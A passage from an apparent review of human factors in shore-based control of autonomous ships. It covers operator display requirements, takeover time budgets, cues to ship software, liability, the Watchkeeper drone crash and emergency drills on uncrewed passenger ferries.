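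The participant was more cautious in the diving scenario. As the ship approached an area with divers, the participant said that it was time to worry and that they would slow the ship down, if they had the authority, and contact whoever was responsible. When asked about dropping the anchor, the participant thought a traffic operator should be able to do this if there was no time to call anyone. This would be a new power, because Swedish VTS operators can only give advice. An anchor could injure the divers, which is a reason for any emergency anchoring control to show the operator what is under the ship.

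One participant compared the work to a computer game that an interested fifteen-year-old could play if they could call in experts. Asplund and Ulfvengren take this as a sign that knowing hazards matters more than knowing how to steer. The teenager would still have to recognise when to call, which takes a lot of knowledge, as the kayak scenario shows.

Only one participant was a marine engineer, so it is hard to tell whether participants missed broken components because of the display or because machinery was not their field. Man and Persson (2026) provide more evidence from engineers in *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries*. They observed and interviewed 44 maritime professionals, 17 of them engineers or technical experts. The engineers confirmed that sounds and smells help them find faults early, and the navigators thought that collision-avoidance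 software lacked a mariner's judgement of ambiguous traffic. On one hybrid ferry, engineers estimated that nearly half of all alarms were false, so someone used to that system would have good reason to expect a harmless explanation for an alarm.

### Seven requirements for a screen

The BOAUT sessions support seven requirements for an operator's screen, all drawn from the participants' reasoning. The designs in the right-hand column are inferences and would need their own trials.

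| What the sessions revealed | What the screen should do |
|---|---|
| Operators understand hazards at sea better than technical faults | State what each fault prevents the ship from doing |
| Familiar situations invite ordinary explanations | Let the operator question the reason for a warning or a new route |
| People need less information as danger gets closer | Remove details that do not affect the immediate decision |
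| Useful information may come from unreliable sources | Show the source, age and certainty of each report |
| A situation can change after the ship has responded | Keep the incident open until the danger has passed |
| Operators may see a risk before the ship's software does | Let them send the ship a cue without taking full control |
| Traffic habits differ from place to place | Mark critical areas and their local hazards |

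Questioning a reason means asking follow-up questions about it, not only opening a longer explanation. For the kayaks, the operator might ask which sensors detected them, how many the software is tracking and what it will do if one turns round. If it would do nothing, the operator has found that weakness before a kayak turns.

For an imminent collision, Asplund and Ulfvengren would show only the two vessels and any hazards that affect their paths. If there is more time, the screen could add past movements, predicted tracks and the signals that the vessels have exchanged. This filtering has a serious weakness in the cases that BOAUT studied, because the software decides which details are relevant and may hide an unforeseen hazard that it has misjudged. The camera picture should therefore stay visible and unfiltered, and one press should restore everything else.

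People also differ in how much they want to see. One participant gave the example of piloting a ship with a very bare chart and then handing over to a colleague with completely different preferences. If something goes wrong, whoever has to steer may be under stress and need detailed depths. Resetting the display to a standard layout at every handover would avoid this mismatch, and each operator could then adjust it.

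Reports from the public need different treatment from sensor readings. The ship's designers will probably keep such reports out of its software, because every outside source is another way for an attacker to get in, but an operator can still use them. A phone call about divers might appear on the chart as "divers reported 14:05, unconfirmed", with a circle showing how uncertain the position is. Slowing down for a false report delays the ship by a few minutes, so the operator can do it without waiting for confirmation.

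Under the fifth requirement, the kayak alert would stay open until the ship had passed every kayak, even if the operator had acknowledged it. If the group split up, the incident would reappear at the top of the screen. An operator watching three ships can't be expected to remember to look again.

Later work has taken up the idea of critical areas. In *The Remote Support Centre*, Klang, Lindkvist and colleagues (2025) worked with three Swedish ferry companies to learn what help their crews would want from shore. In a simulator, a skipper pointed out a turn around an island where a vessel had run aground after hurriedly switching routes. The team proposed "critical zones" in which shore staff would temporarily support the crew's navigation. It has connected three ferries to a centre in Stockholm, but had not tried the zones in live traffic when it published its results.

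### Cues instead of takeover

A cue is information or advice that the operator sends while the ship's automation keeps control. In the kayak scenario, the operator could mark one kayak as "may turn back", and the ship's software would give that kayak more room. Asplund and Ulfvengren proposed cues partly because operators who are good at spotting risk might otherwise take over when the risk is still low. Cues also avoid a handover and use the operator's judgement of the traffic without requiring skill at steering from a screen.

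The ship's software can act only on cues that its designers have prepared it to receive, and they cannot prepare one for every hazard they did not foresee. General cues, such as "stay 200 metres from this point", "slow down" and "treat this object as a person", would avoid much of this problem because they make sense whatever the hazard is.

A cue can also cause mode confusion. After sending one, an operator may believe that the ship is already turning when its software has rejected the cue or is still processing it. The screen should show whether the software has accepted the cue, the ship's intended manoeuvre and the time left for an override. For example, a ship at 6 knots would reach a kayak 300 metres ahead in about 97 seconds. If the ship needs 60 seconds to get clear, a cue or an override can work only in the first 37 seconds. The operator should take over if no confirmation arrives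 in the first 15 seconds or so.

The University of York's *Boundaries Of AUTonomy (BOAUT)* lists three topics that need more attention, including the use of human insight to support a ship's artificial intelligence without the operator taking full control. The university ran the research programme that supported the BOAUT project.

*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to help a boat respond to hazards that ordinary collision-avoidance software does not interpret, such as a flag that warns of divers. The system gives a camera picture to a vision-language model, an AI model that can interpret both images and text. Software first draws several short paths over open water, and the model picks the most cautious one or tells the boat to stay where it is. The boat follows that choice until the operator takes over with a joystick.

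The team tested this on 40 harbour scenes with fires, diver flags, people in the water or improvised signs. At least 11 raters judged the possible paths in each scene. The best model chose a path that most of the raters found acceptable in 68 percent of scenes, compared with 45 percent for always staying in place and 50 percent for always keeping to starboard. With so few scenes, these differences are uncertain. The models were better at describing a hazard than at choosing a path around it.

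The models had the most trouble with diver flags. Of their answers about these flags, 64 percent fell into the lowest-scoring quarter of all answers, compared with about 1 percent for fires. The models often missed the small flag or mistook it for a buoy. These models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better, but a small flag would still be easy to miss in a poor camera picture. An operator who had heard about the divers by phone would know about them even if the camera never showed them.

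Such a model might also make cues more flexible, because an operator could type "divers near the orange buoy" without a button for it. This feature would need its own trial, including cases in which the model misinterprets the message.

Christensen and colleagues also ran the whole sequence five times with a real boat and operators ashore. The researchers triggered the alert by hand, and the model took about 30 seconds to choose. The operators wanted a permanent display of who had control, short texts, hazard labels on the camera image and the time the system last detected the object. The last request closely matches BOAUT's finding about uncertainty, although five runs of one scenario are too few to settle a design.

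### The safety case and the operator's share of the blame

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers normally identify a hazard, set a requirement that deals with it and test that the finished system meets it. BOAUT developed a concept for how an ROC could contribute to such a case. The project assumed that the case for identified hazards must hold without relying on the operator, who provides extra protection against hazards that were not identified.

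Nobody can put a reliable success rate on that extra protection, because there is no list of unforeseen hazards to test against. Evidence about the operator's working conditions is easier to obtain. An owner can show that alerts arrive, that the controls still work after major failures and that operators have the authority to use them. The owner can also test operators with scenarios that outsiders write and keep secret from the design team. None of this would prove that an operator can handle every surprise, but it would support the case better than merely stating that a human will intervene.

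A safety case that makes the operator the last safeguard could do harm, because any accident can then look like the operator's failure. The University of York's list of open topics includes the risk that operators could be blamed unfairly for outcomes they had no meaningful influence on. The participant in the diving scenario would have slowed the ship "if it is within my mandate". A VTS operator in that position might see the danger clearly but have no right to stop the ship.

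Researchers use the term "meaningful human control" for the conditions under which a person can affect what happens. In Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance*, the safety researcher Gunhild Sætren lists authority, situation awareness, time and a genuine ability to intervene. An emergency button provides none of the first three, so it doesn't help an operator who needs 60 seconds to understand an alarm if the ship will hit a rock in 40 seconds.

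An ROC should therefore record when each alert appeared, what was on the screen, how much time remained, whether the controls responded and what the operator was allowed to do. Investigators could then tell whether an operator was careless or had no chance of handling the emergency.

Collin, in a chapter on shipowners' liability, raises almost the opposite concern, that a remote crew may sometimes be drastically harder to blame than one on board. A shipowner's liability can depend on finding that somebody was negligent, so Collin looks for other ways to establish negligence when the remote crew cannot be blamed. Both concerns can be right, because an employer or the press may blame an operator whom a court would clear, and the people harmed may still need somebody to pay. The MASS Code does not determine civil or criminal liability, according to UiT's *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties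 and the Architecture of Control*.

One ferry operator in Man and Persson's study planned to leave authority with the captains at first and expand the shore centre's responsibilities in stages, but the rules for transferring control during those stages were largely undefined. Participants feared that unclear authority could lead to hesitation or conflicting actions in an emergency.

Asplund and Ulfvengren also worry about the engineers' accountability. When most of the automation has failed, the operator depends heavily on the information the engineers' system still provides, and a wrong reading could decide the outcome. An engineering firm might therefore protect itself by shutting down the information services and leaving the operator with only basic support. A screen that marks doubtful readings and shows their age would be more useful to the operator than a blank one, but the firm would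 have to accept responsibility for it.

### Should engineers' work change as well?

Asplund and Ulfvengren conclude that designers should apply human-centred design to the engineers' own work as well as the operator's. Engineers cannot specify a screen for a situation nobody has foreseen, so the quality of their screens depends on how much they know about the people around the ship, including divers, kayakers and fishing crews. Employees who keep in touch with outsiders ("gatekeepers") bring much of this knowledge into a firm informally, and colleagues ("liaisons") pass it between departments. The firm should support these people. It should also connect development closely with daily operations, so that engineers hear quickly about odd behaviour and near misses.

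The reasoning is plausible, but the trials provide little direct evidence for it. The researchers interviewed operators and inferred from their answers what engineers need. They acknowledge that they did not study any engineering firm. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 projects from the same research programme, including BOAUT. Only one, on ambulance services, had applied a method for understanding the wider system of people, tools and organisations in which the technology would work.

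Work on *milliAmpere2*, a Norwegian prototype for an autonomous passenger ferry with an ROC, supports part of the argument. Aminoff (2025) examined the project in *Mapping Human-Centred Design in Innovation-Driven Projects*. Human-centred design was a priority from the start, and the project produced 12 academic publications and 9 student theses between 2019 and 2024. Even so, Aminoff found no human-centred requirements that anyone had traced into the specifications engineers build from.

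Aminoff's remedy, a nine-level scale of how ready a system is for human use, is more formal than gatekeepers and liaisons. Each level has its own questions and evidence. The ferry was already in real-world trials but had not fully reached level 3, at which a project must have established its human-centred requirements. With a formal scale, somebody can notice a missing requirement, whereas an informal network may fail unnoticed. But the scale is less likely than the network to capture a kayaker's complaint that fits none of its questions, so a firm probably needs both.

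Another approach is to foresee more hazards. Neurohr and colleagues propose a database of hazards for certifying ROCs, organised by the parts of a general ROC design where hazards could arise. Going through the parts one by one should reveal some hazards that a designer would otherwise miss. No one can tell from the database whether it is complete, but an entry could be added after each near miss, which would provide a specific place to record the feedback from operations.

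The Swedish ferry project came closest to what Asplund and Ulfvengren recommend. Klang and colleagues brought skippers, shipowners and technical experts together in simulators to decide which of the thousands of signals on a ferry were worth sending ashore. They worked out, for instance, that unusual rudder movements could be a sign to a shore operator that a crew was struggling in poor visibility. In live tests in the summer of 2024, staff ashore used the signals to check batteries, generators and alarms, and reported their status in daily contact with the crews. Sorting the signals was still a huge task, and many kept the names engineers had given them. A battery charger alarm, for example, appeared on the operator's screen as "Im_Bat_charger_24V_alarm_PS".

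## Experiments on taking control from ashore

The BOAUT participants had unlimited time to reason about a ship in trouble. Other researchers have timed the same job to find out how many ships one person can supervise and how quickly that person can take over. Their results are more useful for comparing working conditions than for setting a safe takeover time. A drone crash in Wales also shows that operators who act within seconds can make matters worse.

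### Six ships on the open ocean

MUNIN (Maritime Unmanned Navigation through Intelligence in Networks), an early European Union project on autonomous ships, planned for one operator to watch six ships. Thomas Porathe, a design researcher at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, worked on the project from 2013 to 2015. In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* (2023), he recalls that the figure applied to the open ocean with very little traffic. An operator would watch fewer ships in complicated waters, and probably only one during mooring. Each shift would mix port entries and narrow passages with quiet ocean crossings.

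MUNIN's figure of six ships per operator was a planning assumption for easy conditions. *Design for resilient human-system interaction in autonomy* (2021) lists MUNIN as its example of ocean transport with undemanding navigation, and puts coastal routes with heavy traffic in a separate class. An owner who plans to run ships through a Norwegian fjord therefore can't rely on the same figure.

It is also hard to say how well anyone could follow six ships. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, say that MUNIN produced findings on operators' workload and validated its interface designs within the project. The six-ship experiment by Man and others, described earlier, does not answer the question, because its unadapted bridge equipment may have caused more trouble than the number of ships.

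Under MUNIN's rule, a ship that lost its data link should stop. In *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* (2021), Porathe argues that this is not always wise. A ship alone in mid-ocean might as well carry on for a while, whereas one in a busy lane in the English Channel should check for traffic and leave the lane before stopping or anchoring. In both cases, the software on board has to act without the operator.

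### One ship or three, 20 seconds or 60

Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested several working conditions at once. Their 32 participants supervised simulated autonomous ferries from a control centre ashore. Each participant had to intervene twice. In the first event the automation detected a critical situation and handed over control, and in the second the operator had to detect the situation and take control unprompted. The team varied five conditions:

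| Condition | Alternatives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Navigators or video game players | Both had useful skills; neither group excelled |
| Quiet watching beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | An effect on boredom, but only minor effects on performance |
| Number of ships | One or three | Worse performance with three |
| Time available | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse performance with 20 seconds |
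| Decision support | Available or not | Worse performance without it |

The result for three ships is the most relevant to current practice, because the engineer at Horten is also responsible for three. However, the participants were trying to prevent accidents to ferries, while the engineer looks after machinery and can still call navigators on board.

To set a limit on ships per operator, a control centre needs to know how much worse operators perform with three ships than with one, and whether better decision support makes up for the difference. Veitch (2023) has published the raw data, including the data needed to measure performance and reaction times, so an owner or a regulator can examine both questions.

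The experiment had few participants for the number of things it tested. Five conditions with two alternatives each make 32 combinations, and there were 32 participants, so each comparison was probably between two groups of 16. Groups of that size reliably reveal only differences of about one standard deviation or larger, which is roughly the typical spread between individuals. The experiment could therefore have missed a moderate advantage of navigators over gamers, or moderate harm from half an hour of watching.

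Another difficulty is that every participant faced the automation's request first and the unannounced event second. By the second event, they had practised once and knew that things went wrong in this simulator, advantages an operator on a quiet night would not have had.

Rødseth and Wennersberg estimate that an operator ashore would very likely need less than a minute. People did worse with 20 seconds than with 60, but nobody had longer than 60 seconds, so the comparison can't show that a minute is enough.

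An operator who oversees several ships may also be busy with one when another raises an alarm. Suppose that each ship needs the operator for ten minutes once every five hours, at random times. When one of three ships raises an alarm, the chance that the operator is already busy with another is about 1 in 15. With six ships it is about 1 in 6. A storm or a fault in shared software would raise both figures, because several ships would need help at once.

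### How the seconds add up

Captains already take over ships they were not watching whenever a junior officer calls them to the bridge. For *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), Wróbel, Formela and colleagues asked 47 master mariners about these calls. The captains said that in an emergency they needed 2.9 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. In the most stressful cases they remembered, they had 8.1 minutes available and used 3.1.

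These times include the walk to the bridge, which an operator already at a console does not have to make. Earlier studies cited by Wróbel and colleagues suggest that someone already in the control room needs about 20 seconds or more. But the captains had an officer to brief them, while a remote operator taking over from software gets only alarms and messages. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 captains found the officer's handover effective, but only 18 said the same of the bridge's alarms and messages.

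The captains gave their response times from memory, which is unreliable, and the sample was small, but the spread of their answers is still informative. Some put their emergency response at as much as ten minutes, and experience made practically no difference to the times they gave. A designer who allows only for the average time will leave too little for many competent people.

A takeover can be set out as a time budget. Suppose a ship and a ferry approach each other almost head-on, each at 12 knots, and the ship's software asks for help when they are 2 nautical miles apart. The gap closes at 24 knots, so they would meet in 300 seconds. The times below are assumptions for an operator who is at the console and free:

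| Step | What happens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The alarm sounds and the operator turns to it | 10 |
| Look | The operator opens the ship's chart, radar and cameras | 20 |
| Understand | The operator works out where the ferry is going and why the software needs help | 60 |
| Decide | The operator chooses a turn | 15 |
| Act | The operator takes the steering, orders the turn and sees the ship confirm it | 15 |
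| Ship responds | The ship swings and gets clear | 120 |
| **Total** | | **240** |

If *d* is the distance at the alarm, *v* the closing speed and *T* the total for all six steps, the time to spare is:

*d* / *v* − *T*

Here that is 60 seconds. Put the other way round, the alarm must come while the vessels are at least 1.6 miles apart.

A short delay can use up the margin. If the operator spends two minutes finishing a task on another ship, the turn comes a minute too late. If rain delays detection until 1.5 miles, the turn comes 15 seconds too late even when the operator has no other task. An operator who takes two minutes instead of one to understand the situation has no margin left.

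Speed is the easiest thing to change. At 6 knots instead of 12, the ship would have 400 seconds from the same alarm, which is 100 more. It might also respond to its rudder more slowly and lose some of that time. Even so, software that detects when the operator is busy could slow the ship before it enters a crowded stretch, even if nothing has gone wrong.

The ship accounts for 120 of the 240 seconds, and no screen can shorten that part. The operator accounts for the other 120 seconds, which is twice the longer window in the NTNU experiment. Participants in that experiment were watching the simulation when the event began, so they could skip most of the noticing and looking.

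### Showing the software's reasons

Understanding takes the operator longer than any other step, and a display that explains the software's plan might shorten it. Van de Merwe points out in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* that remote supervision assumes people can perceive and understand the information about a ship well enough to know when to step in.

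van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*, put this to 34 navigators. The navigators had to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The researchers had arranged the system's reasoning in layers and built displays from them for realistic traffic situations. According to van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the added insight affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload. The thesis concludes that such displays are an important prerequisite for safe supervision.

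An example shows what layers of this kind can add. These are illustrative and not the ones in the experiment:

| The display adds | A mistake the operator could then catch |
|---|---|
| The planned turn | The turn leads towards shallow water |
| The vessels the software has detected | A kayak is on the camera but not on the list |
| The rule it is applying and the paths it predicts | The software expects a ferry to go straight on, but the ferry is about to turn into its berth |
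| The alternatives it rejected | Slowing down would have been safer than turning |

The second layer may be the most valuable in an emergency because the operator can check it against the camera picture in a few seconds, whereas a planned turn looks equally sensible whether or not the software has detected the kayak.

It is encouraging that the displays did not add to workload, but the navigators only had to interpret them. An operator in an ROC would have to do this while answering the radio and monitoring two other ships, and would then have to take control. The experiment measured how well people understood the system, and understanding it is only one part of the time budget.

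The simulator study by Madsen and others, described earlier, supports the result on awareness but also points to a risk of passivity. Someone who reads four good reasons for a turn to starboard may stop looking for reasons against it.

Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares reviewed the wider field, selecting 100 studies published between 2015 and March 2025 from four databases. In their analysis, unsafe actions by operators cluster in handovers and emergencies. They propose a display that estimates the operator's state and adjusts the amount and timing of its explanations. For example, it might show one line to an overloaded operator and the full reasoning to a rested one.

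This could help with the passivity problem, but it conflicts with the use of standard indicators. Two operators looking at the same ship might see different screens, and a colleague called in to help would not know what the software had left out. Any adjustment should keep the alarm, its priority and the name of whoever has control in the same place.

Alerts that operators can feel may help them notice emergencies. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) compared visual and touch alerts for people monitoring autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft. Touch alerts, alone or combined with visual ones, improved situation awareness without raising workload. However, participants rated their own awareness in a questionnaire, and people can be confident that they understand a situation when they don't. A vibrating wristband would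 be easy to try in an ROC, where an operator may be looking at the wrong ship when an alarm comes.

### A display for someone who was not watching

Porathe has proposed a screen for the operator whom an alarm summons after a long quiet spell, or from work on another ship. The "quickly getting into the loop display" opens by itself and shows only what that person needs. In Porathe's example, an autonomous ship meets another vessel that should give way but may not. The screen works as follows:

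1. A chime sounds, and an orange border marks the alert as a warning, for which no manual action is necessary.
2. An icon shows the other vessel as it would look from the bridge.
3. A short text gives the software's analysis, for example that the other vessel must give way and the ship will keep its course and speed.
4. A shrinking red circle shows the time left before the software carries out its next manoeuvre.
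5. Symbols show daylight, wind, current, waves and visibility.
6. The operator can accept the plan, click on an alternative or, as a last resort, take manual control.

Porathe insists that the software always have a plan and begin it without waiting for permission, because of accidents such as the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors, and the automation handed control to a relatively inexperienced pilot who could not make sense of the instruments. All 228 people on board died. Porathe argues that an autonomous ship should never hand over control in this way, and that split-second decisions should stay with the software. By that standard, software should have handled the 20-second event at NTNU.

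For manual control, Porathe would not expect a remote operator to handle the rudder and engine separately, since that skill will probably have faded. The operator would give the ship a heading and speed, or drag its route to a new place on the chart. In an emergency, the operator would take control with a joystick by pressing a button on top of it.

Porathe also wants each operator to work at a declared "readiness level", so that the ship can adapt to how quickly they can respond. An officer who is already following a situation may be ready in seconds, while someone busy with another vessel will probably need minutes. In the head-on example, if the operator needs four minutes instead of two for the human steps, the ship would have to alert them at 2.4 miles instead of 1.6. If its sensors do not reach that far, it should slow down or handle the situation without the operator.

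Porathe acknowledges that the display can select the right information only if the software has diagnosed the problem correctly. A wrong diagnosis produces a neat screen about the wrong problem and wastes the operator's time. If the software detects no problem, no screen opens. A raw camera or radar picture should stay beside the summary, as with the filtered display that Asplund and Ulfvengren proposed.

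For short breaks in the data link, Porathe suggests keeping a copy of the ship's decision software ashore and feeding it the same information. When the link fails, the copy would go on calculating what the ship is probably doing. If it did not account for a current of one knot, its estimate of the ship's position would be off by about 60 metres after two minutes and 300 after ten. The screen would have to show this growing uncertainty around the position and label the position as an estimate, since the officers of the *Royal Majesty* mistook an estimate of this kind for a measured position. The copy is also not an independent check, because it would share any flaw in the ship's software.

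None of these ideas has been properly tested. Porathe wrote in 2021 that they came from desk research because the pandemic had prevented interviews and focus groups with users. The 2023 paper also describes concepts. In a sea trial by Christensen and colleagues, five people took over a real boat. The scenario was closer to the one these ideas address than the interface was to the proposed design. Each participant played a captain ashore who was responsible for ten ferries and had to deal with one of them. The team used the sessions to improve its interface and did not compare it with another.

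A fair test of Porathe's screen would give half the operators an ordinary display and include some alarms that the software misdiagnoses. If the screen saves 20 seconds when the software is right and adds a minute when it is wrong, it saves time on average only if the software is right more than three-quarters of the time. Even then, a few takeovers could go very badly.

### The Watchkeeper crash

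On 13 June 2018 a British military drone called a Watchkeeper crashed at West Wales Airport after its crew took what they thought was emergency action. Lynch, Banks and colleagues studied the accident in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* to find lessons for designers of shore centres. Five people were in the ground control station, including two pilots and an instructor. With crosswinds gusting to 15 knots, the pilot in charge had decided to land early, using the automatic system.

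| Moment | What the aircraft was doing | What the crew understood |
|---|---|---|
| Touchdown | It touched the runway, but its landing system sensed no contact with the ground | Air traffic control reported a touchdown, which normally meant that it had landed |
| Drift to the right | It left the runway's centreline and moved over the grass; the system aborted the landing to go round again | The camera showed grass, so it had landed there |
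| Manual abort | It did not respond, because it had already aborted | It was still on the ground |
| Engine cut | It fell from 40 feet, glided across a road and hit a tree | Cutting the engine would stop it on the grass |

The automation had failed to detect the touchdown, but its response was safe. The crew caused the crash by cutting the engine. The military investigators also concluded that the engine cut caused the crash, and named the crew's loss of situation awareness as one of the factors behind the crew's decision to cut it.

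The crew had little time. Lynch and colleagues put the manual abort four seconds after the automatic one in their timeline, but two seconds after it in their narrative. The engine was cut two seconds after the manual abort. The crew also had good reasons for their belief. Aircraft had drifted off the centreline at this airport before, and the crew knew from trials that a Watchkeeper slows down much faster on grass, so the engine had to be cut quickly.

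Another display showed a notice of the automatic abort, along with the flight mode, altitude and climb rate. Any of these would have contradicted the picture of an aircraft sitting on grass, but the notice was inconspicuous and everyone was absorbed in the video. The camera was meant for reconnaissance, not landing, and was facing backwards at the time to protect its lens. One pilot had already reported a drift to the left when the aircraft was drifting right.

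This counts against relying on cameras to show an operator what is happening. Video feels like direct evidence even when it leaves out the most important information, in this case height. Lynch and colleagues mention earlier work on an interface for uncrewed boats, in which added visual and audio feedback improved performance on tasks such as avoiding collisions and answering alarms. The same work found a high risk of mode errors when operators were distracted, including by the view from the rear camera.

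Lynch and colleagues suggest a more prominent notice with a sound, and either switching off the video during landing or teaching pilots when to use it. Two further changes follow from the sequence of events. The system could have answered the manual abort with "Already aborted, climbing", since a command that changes nothing is a good time to correct a pilot's false belief. The engine control could also have shown "Airborne, 40 feet" before cutting the engine, though this might delay a necessary cut in a real emergency on the ground.

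A ship's crew has more time than a landing drone's, but because the ship is so heavy, they must decide earlier and will see a mistake later. Suppose the software has begun a turn to starboard to pass behind a ferry. An operator opens the camera view, sees the ferry moving across the picture, thinks the ship has failed to react and orders full astern. The ship loses speed and steering halfway through a turn that would have worked. Porathe's screen would help here only if it showed a manoeuvre in progress as clearly as one still to come.

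Porathe draws nearly the opposite lesson from the *Viking Sky*, where automatic protection shut down the engines in a storm. Porathe thinks the crew should have had a button to defer the shutdown and risk the engines to save the ship. Porathe leaves open who should have the final say when person and software disagree, and the two accidents suggest that neither should always have it. A workable rule might depend on whether the order can be undone. The ship would carry out a change of course or speed at once, but before stopping the only engine or dropping an anchor, it would display its present state and what the order would do.

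The analysis covers a single accident. The researchers and four experts reconstructed the crew's thinking from the official report, already knowing how the flight had ended. The analysis explains convincingly why cutting the engine made sense to the crew, but it can't show that a louder notice would have stopped them.

### Volunteers who expect an alarm

Volunteers in a simulator session know that something will go wrong, but they can still miss a rare failure. In *Near-Perfect Automation*, an experiment outside shipping, 73 participants monitored three search feeds for 40 minutes, during which the automation made just two mistakes. Only 34 percent of participants noticed when it missed something, while 67 percent noticed its false alarm. An operator whose ships have run faultlessly for months has far less reason to be suspicious than a volunteer in an experiment.

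Short sessions can also understate the effects of boredom. The longest quiet period in the experiment by Veitch and colleagues was 30 minutes, so it ended at about Bainbridge's limit for close attention, when lapses should begin. Its finding of minor effects on performance is therefore weak evidence of how an operator would perform in the sixth hour of a night shift.

Students and gamers lack the experience that lets a captain sense trouble early, and they may be more at ease with screens. They are poor stand-ins for operators who come from ships' bridges today, but may be fairly representative of later operators, who will never have handled a ship by hand. Researchers could therefore report results for students and experienced navigators separately, as the NTNU team did for navigators and gamers.

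Larger exercises can reproduce more of the work. MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, had 12 naval professionals operate a simulated frigate and four uncrewed vessels over two days that included unexpected events. They worked in different rooms, linked by headsets, and could walk about and talk as they would at sea. Exercises like this can reveal confusion between team members, which cannot arise when one volunteer works alone at a console. But 12 people make up very few teams, so the results are a weak basis for estimating takeover times.

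Operations centres could collect better data on response times themselves. Their software can log when each alarm sounds, when the operator opens that ship's display and when the operator sends the first relevant command. It should also record how many ships the operator was overseeing and what the operator was doing when the alarm sounded. After a few hundred alarms, a centre could plan for its slowest 5 percent of responses instead of a laboratory average.

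Real emergencies will be too rare to fill such a log, so the centre would also need unannounced drills. For example, a ship in clear, open water could send a request for help with a simulated fault at three in the morning. The drill must not teach operators to treat real alarms as tests, so they should learn that it was a drill only after carrying out the correct response. That response should therefore be harmless on a ship with no fault, such as slowing down or changing course by ten degrees.

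## Handling an emergency on a ferry without crew

A remote operator who takes control in time cannot put out a fire by hand or help a child into a life vest. On a cargo ship with nobody aboard, the operator can seal a burning compartment and accept the damage, but on a small ferry, passengers may be standing directly above that compartment.

In *Analysing the Need for Safety Crew Onboard Autonomous Passenger Ships*, Holte and Wennersberg (2023) reviewed the emergency instructions for two planned autonomous services in Norway. They noted that a small ferry very often needs as many people for passenger safety as for daily operation. Software that steers the ferry therefore does not remove the need for crew. They judged that by about 2027, technology could detect a fire, start the extinguishing system and alert the ROC, but somebody on board would still have to put out a small fire among the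 seats, calm frightened people, check life jackets and launch a life raft. The raft's release is easy to automate, but somebody has to decide when and on which side of the ship to launch it, considering the wind, waves and smoke.

The Japanese ferry *Olympia Dream Seto* can carry 500 people and docks itself, but it has crew on board to respond in emergencies, according to The Japan News' *Autonomous Passenger Ship Connects Mainland with Remote Island in Seto Inland Sea* (2026). The IMO's new Code covers only cargo ships, so an owner who wants to sail a ferry without crew needs approval from a national authority. In Norway, the owner must show that the ferry would be at least as safe as a conventional one.

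### Drills on a Stockholm ferry

*MF Estelle*, which carries up to 24 passengers, has run on a 700-metre canal route in Stockholm since 2023. One operator on board starts each crossing and watches while the ferry steers and docks itself. Torghatten, which operates the ferry, is working with the Swedish research institute RISE on what would have to change if that person moved ashore. RISE's *Emergency preparedness on autonomous passenger ferries & ROCs (EMERGE)* describes the two-and-a-half-year project, which has a budget of about 3.5 million kronor and covers people overboard, evacuation and lost communication from the viewpoints of the ROC, the ferry and the rescue services.

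Two conference papers report EMERGE's exercises. *Reframing Procedures and Teamwork for Man Overboard (MOB) Scenarios* (Bram, Costa and colleagues, 2025) describes a setup with one person kept on board. *Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries* (Costa, Bram and colleagues, 2026) describes one with that person removed too. The second paper's acknowledgements name EMERGE as its source and give the same grant number that RISE lists for the project.

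The first study consisted of three drills with three mariners, who had to recover a floating life vest that stood in for a person. In two drills, one operator did everything on board while talking by phone to a safety officer ashore. In the third, a second mariner steered from a mock ROC, which was the ferry's own bridge with the windows covered.

The 2026 exercise used the same kind of mock ROC, with one operator acting as the ferry's master. Three researchers played passengers, and three members of the Stockholm Fire Department served as the rescuers. A dummy went overboard and the firefighters recovered it. A simulated battery fire then sent smoke onto the deck, and the passengers moved to the rescue boat. Finally, the operator lost control of the ferry, which drifted towards an object until the operator dropped the anchor and the firefighters took the ferry in tow. The researchers recorded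 the exercise and interviewed the firefighters and the operator afterwards.

This was a single run with one operator in warm, calm weather, and everyone had been briefed on the scenarios. The operator could also feel the ferry move, unlike anyone ashore.

### A battery fire, minute by minute

Suppose a similar ferry, with 24 passengers and no crew, is halfway along the route when a battery below deck overheats. The operator must first decide whether to head for a quay or stop. At 4 knots, the ferry is never more than about three minutes from one of its quays. The firefighters estimated that a rescue boat would take about 15 minutes, or up to 45 if crews were busy. The operator in the exercise thought that in a city, the shore is always closer, and getting passengers off there is always faster and safer. The ferry should therefore keep going to a quay if its thrusters work.

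A Norwegian design takes the other approach. *New Design Solutions and Procedures for Ensuring Meaningful Human Control* (Thieme, Ramos and colleagues, 2023) describes a 25-passenger ferry, planned for the town of Florø, that holds its position or anchors when it detects a fire. A safety supervisor then comes out in a dedicated boat, which can arrive within minutes. The route is 2.6 kilometres long, so the nearest quay could be seven or eight minutes away. Both choices make sense for their own routes, and a display such as "Quay 3 min, rescue boat 15 min" would let an operator compare them easily.

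In the timeline below, the fire also stops the thrusters, so the Stockholm ferry cannot reach the quay. The times are illustrative, except the 15 minutes for the rescue boat.

| Minute | Remote operator | Passengers | Rescue services |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sees which battery is hot; shuts the ventilation and starts the extinguishing system | Smell smoke and hear an announcement that somebody ashore knows | Do not know yet |
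| 1 | Sees that the thrusters have stopped; drops the anchor and calls for help | Move upwind of the smoke | Need the position, the type of vessel, what is burning and how many people are aboard |
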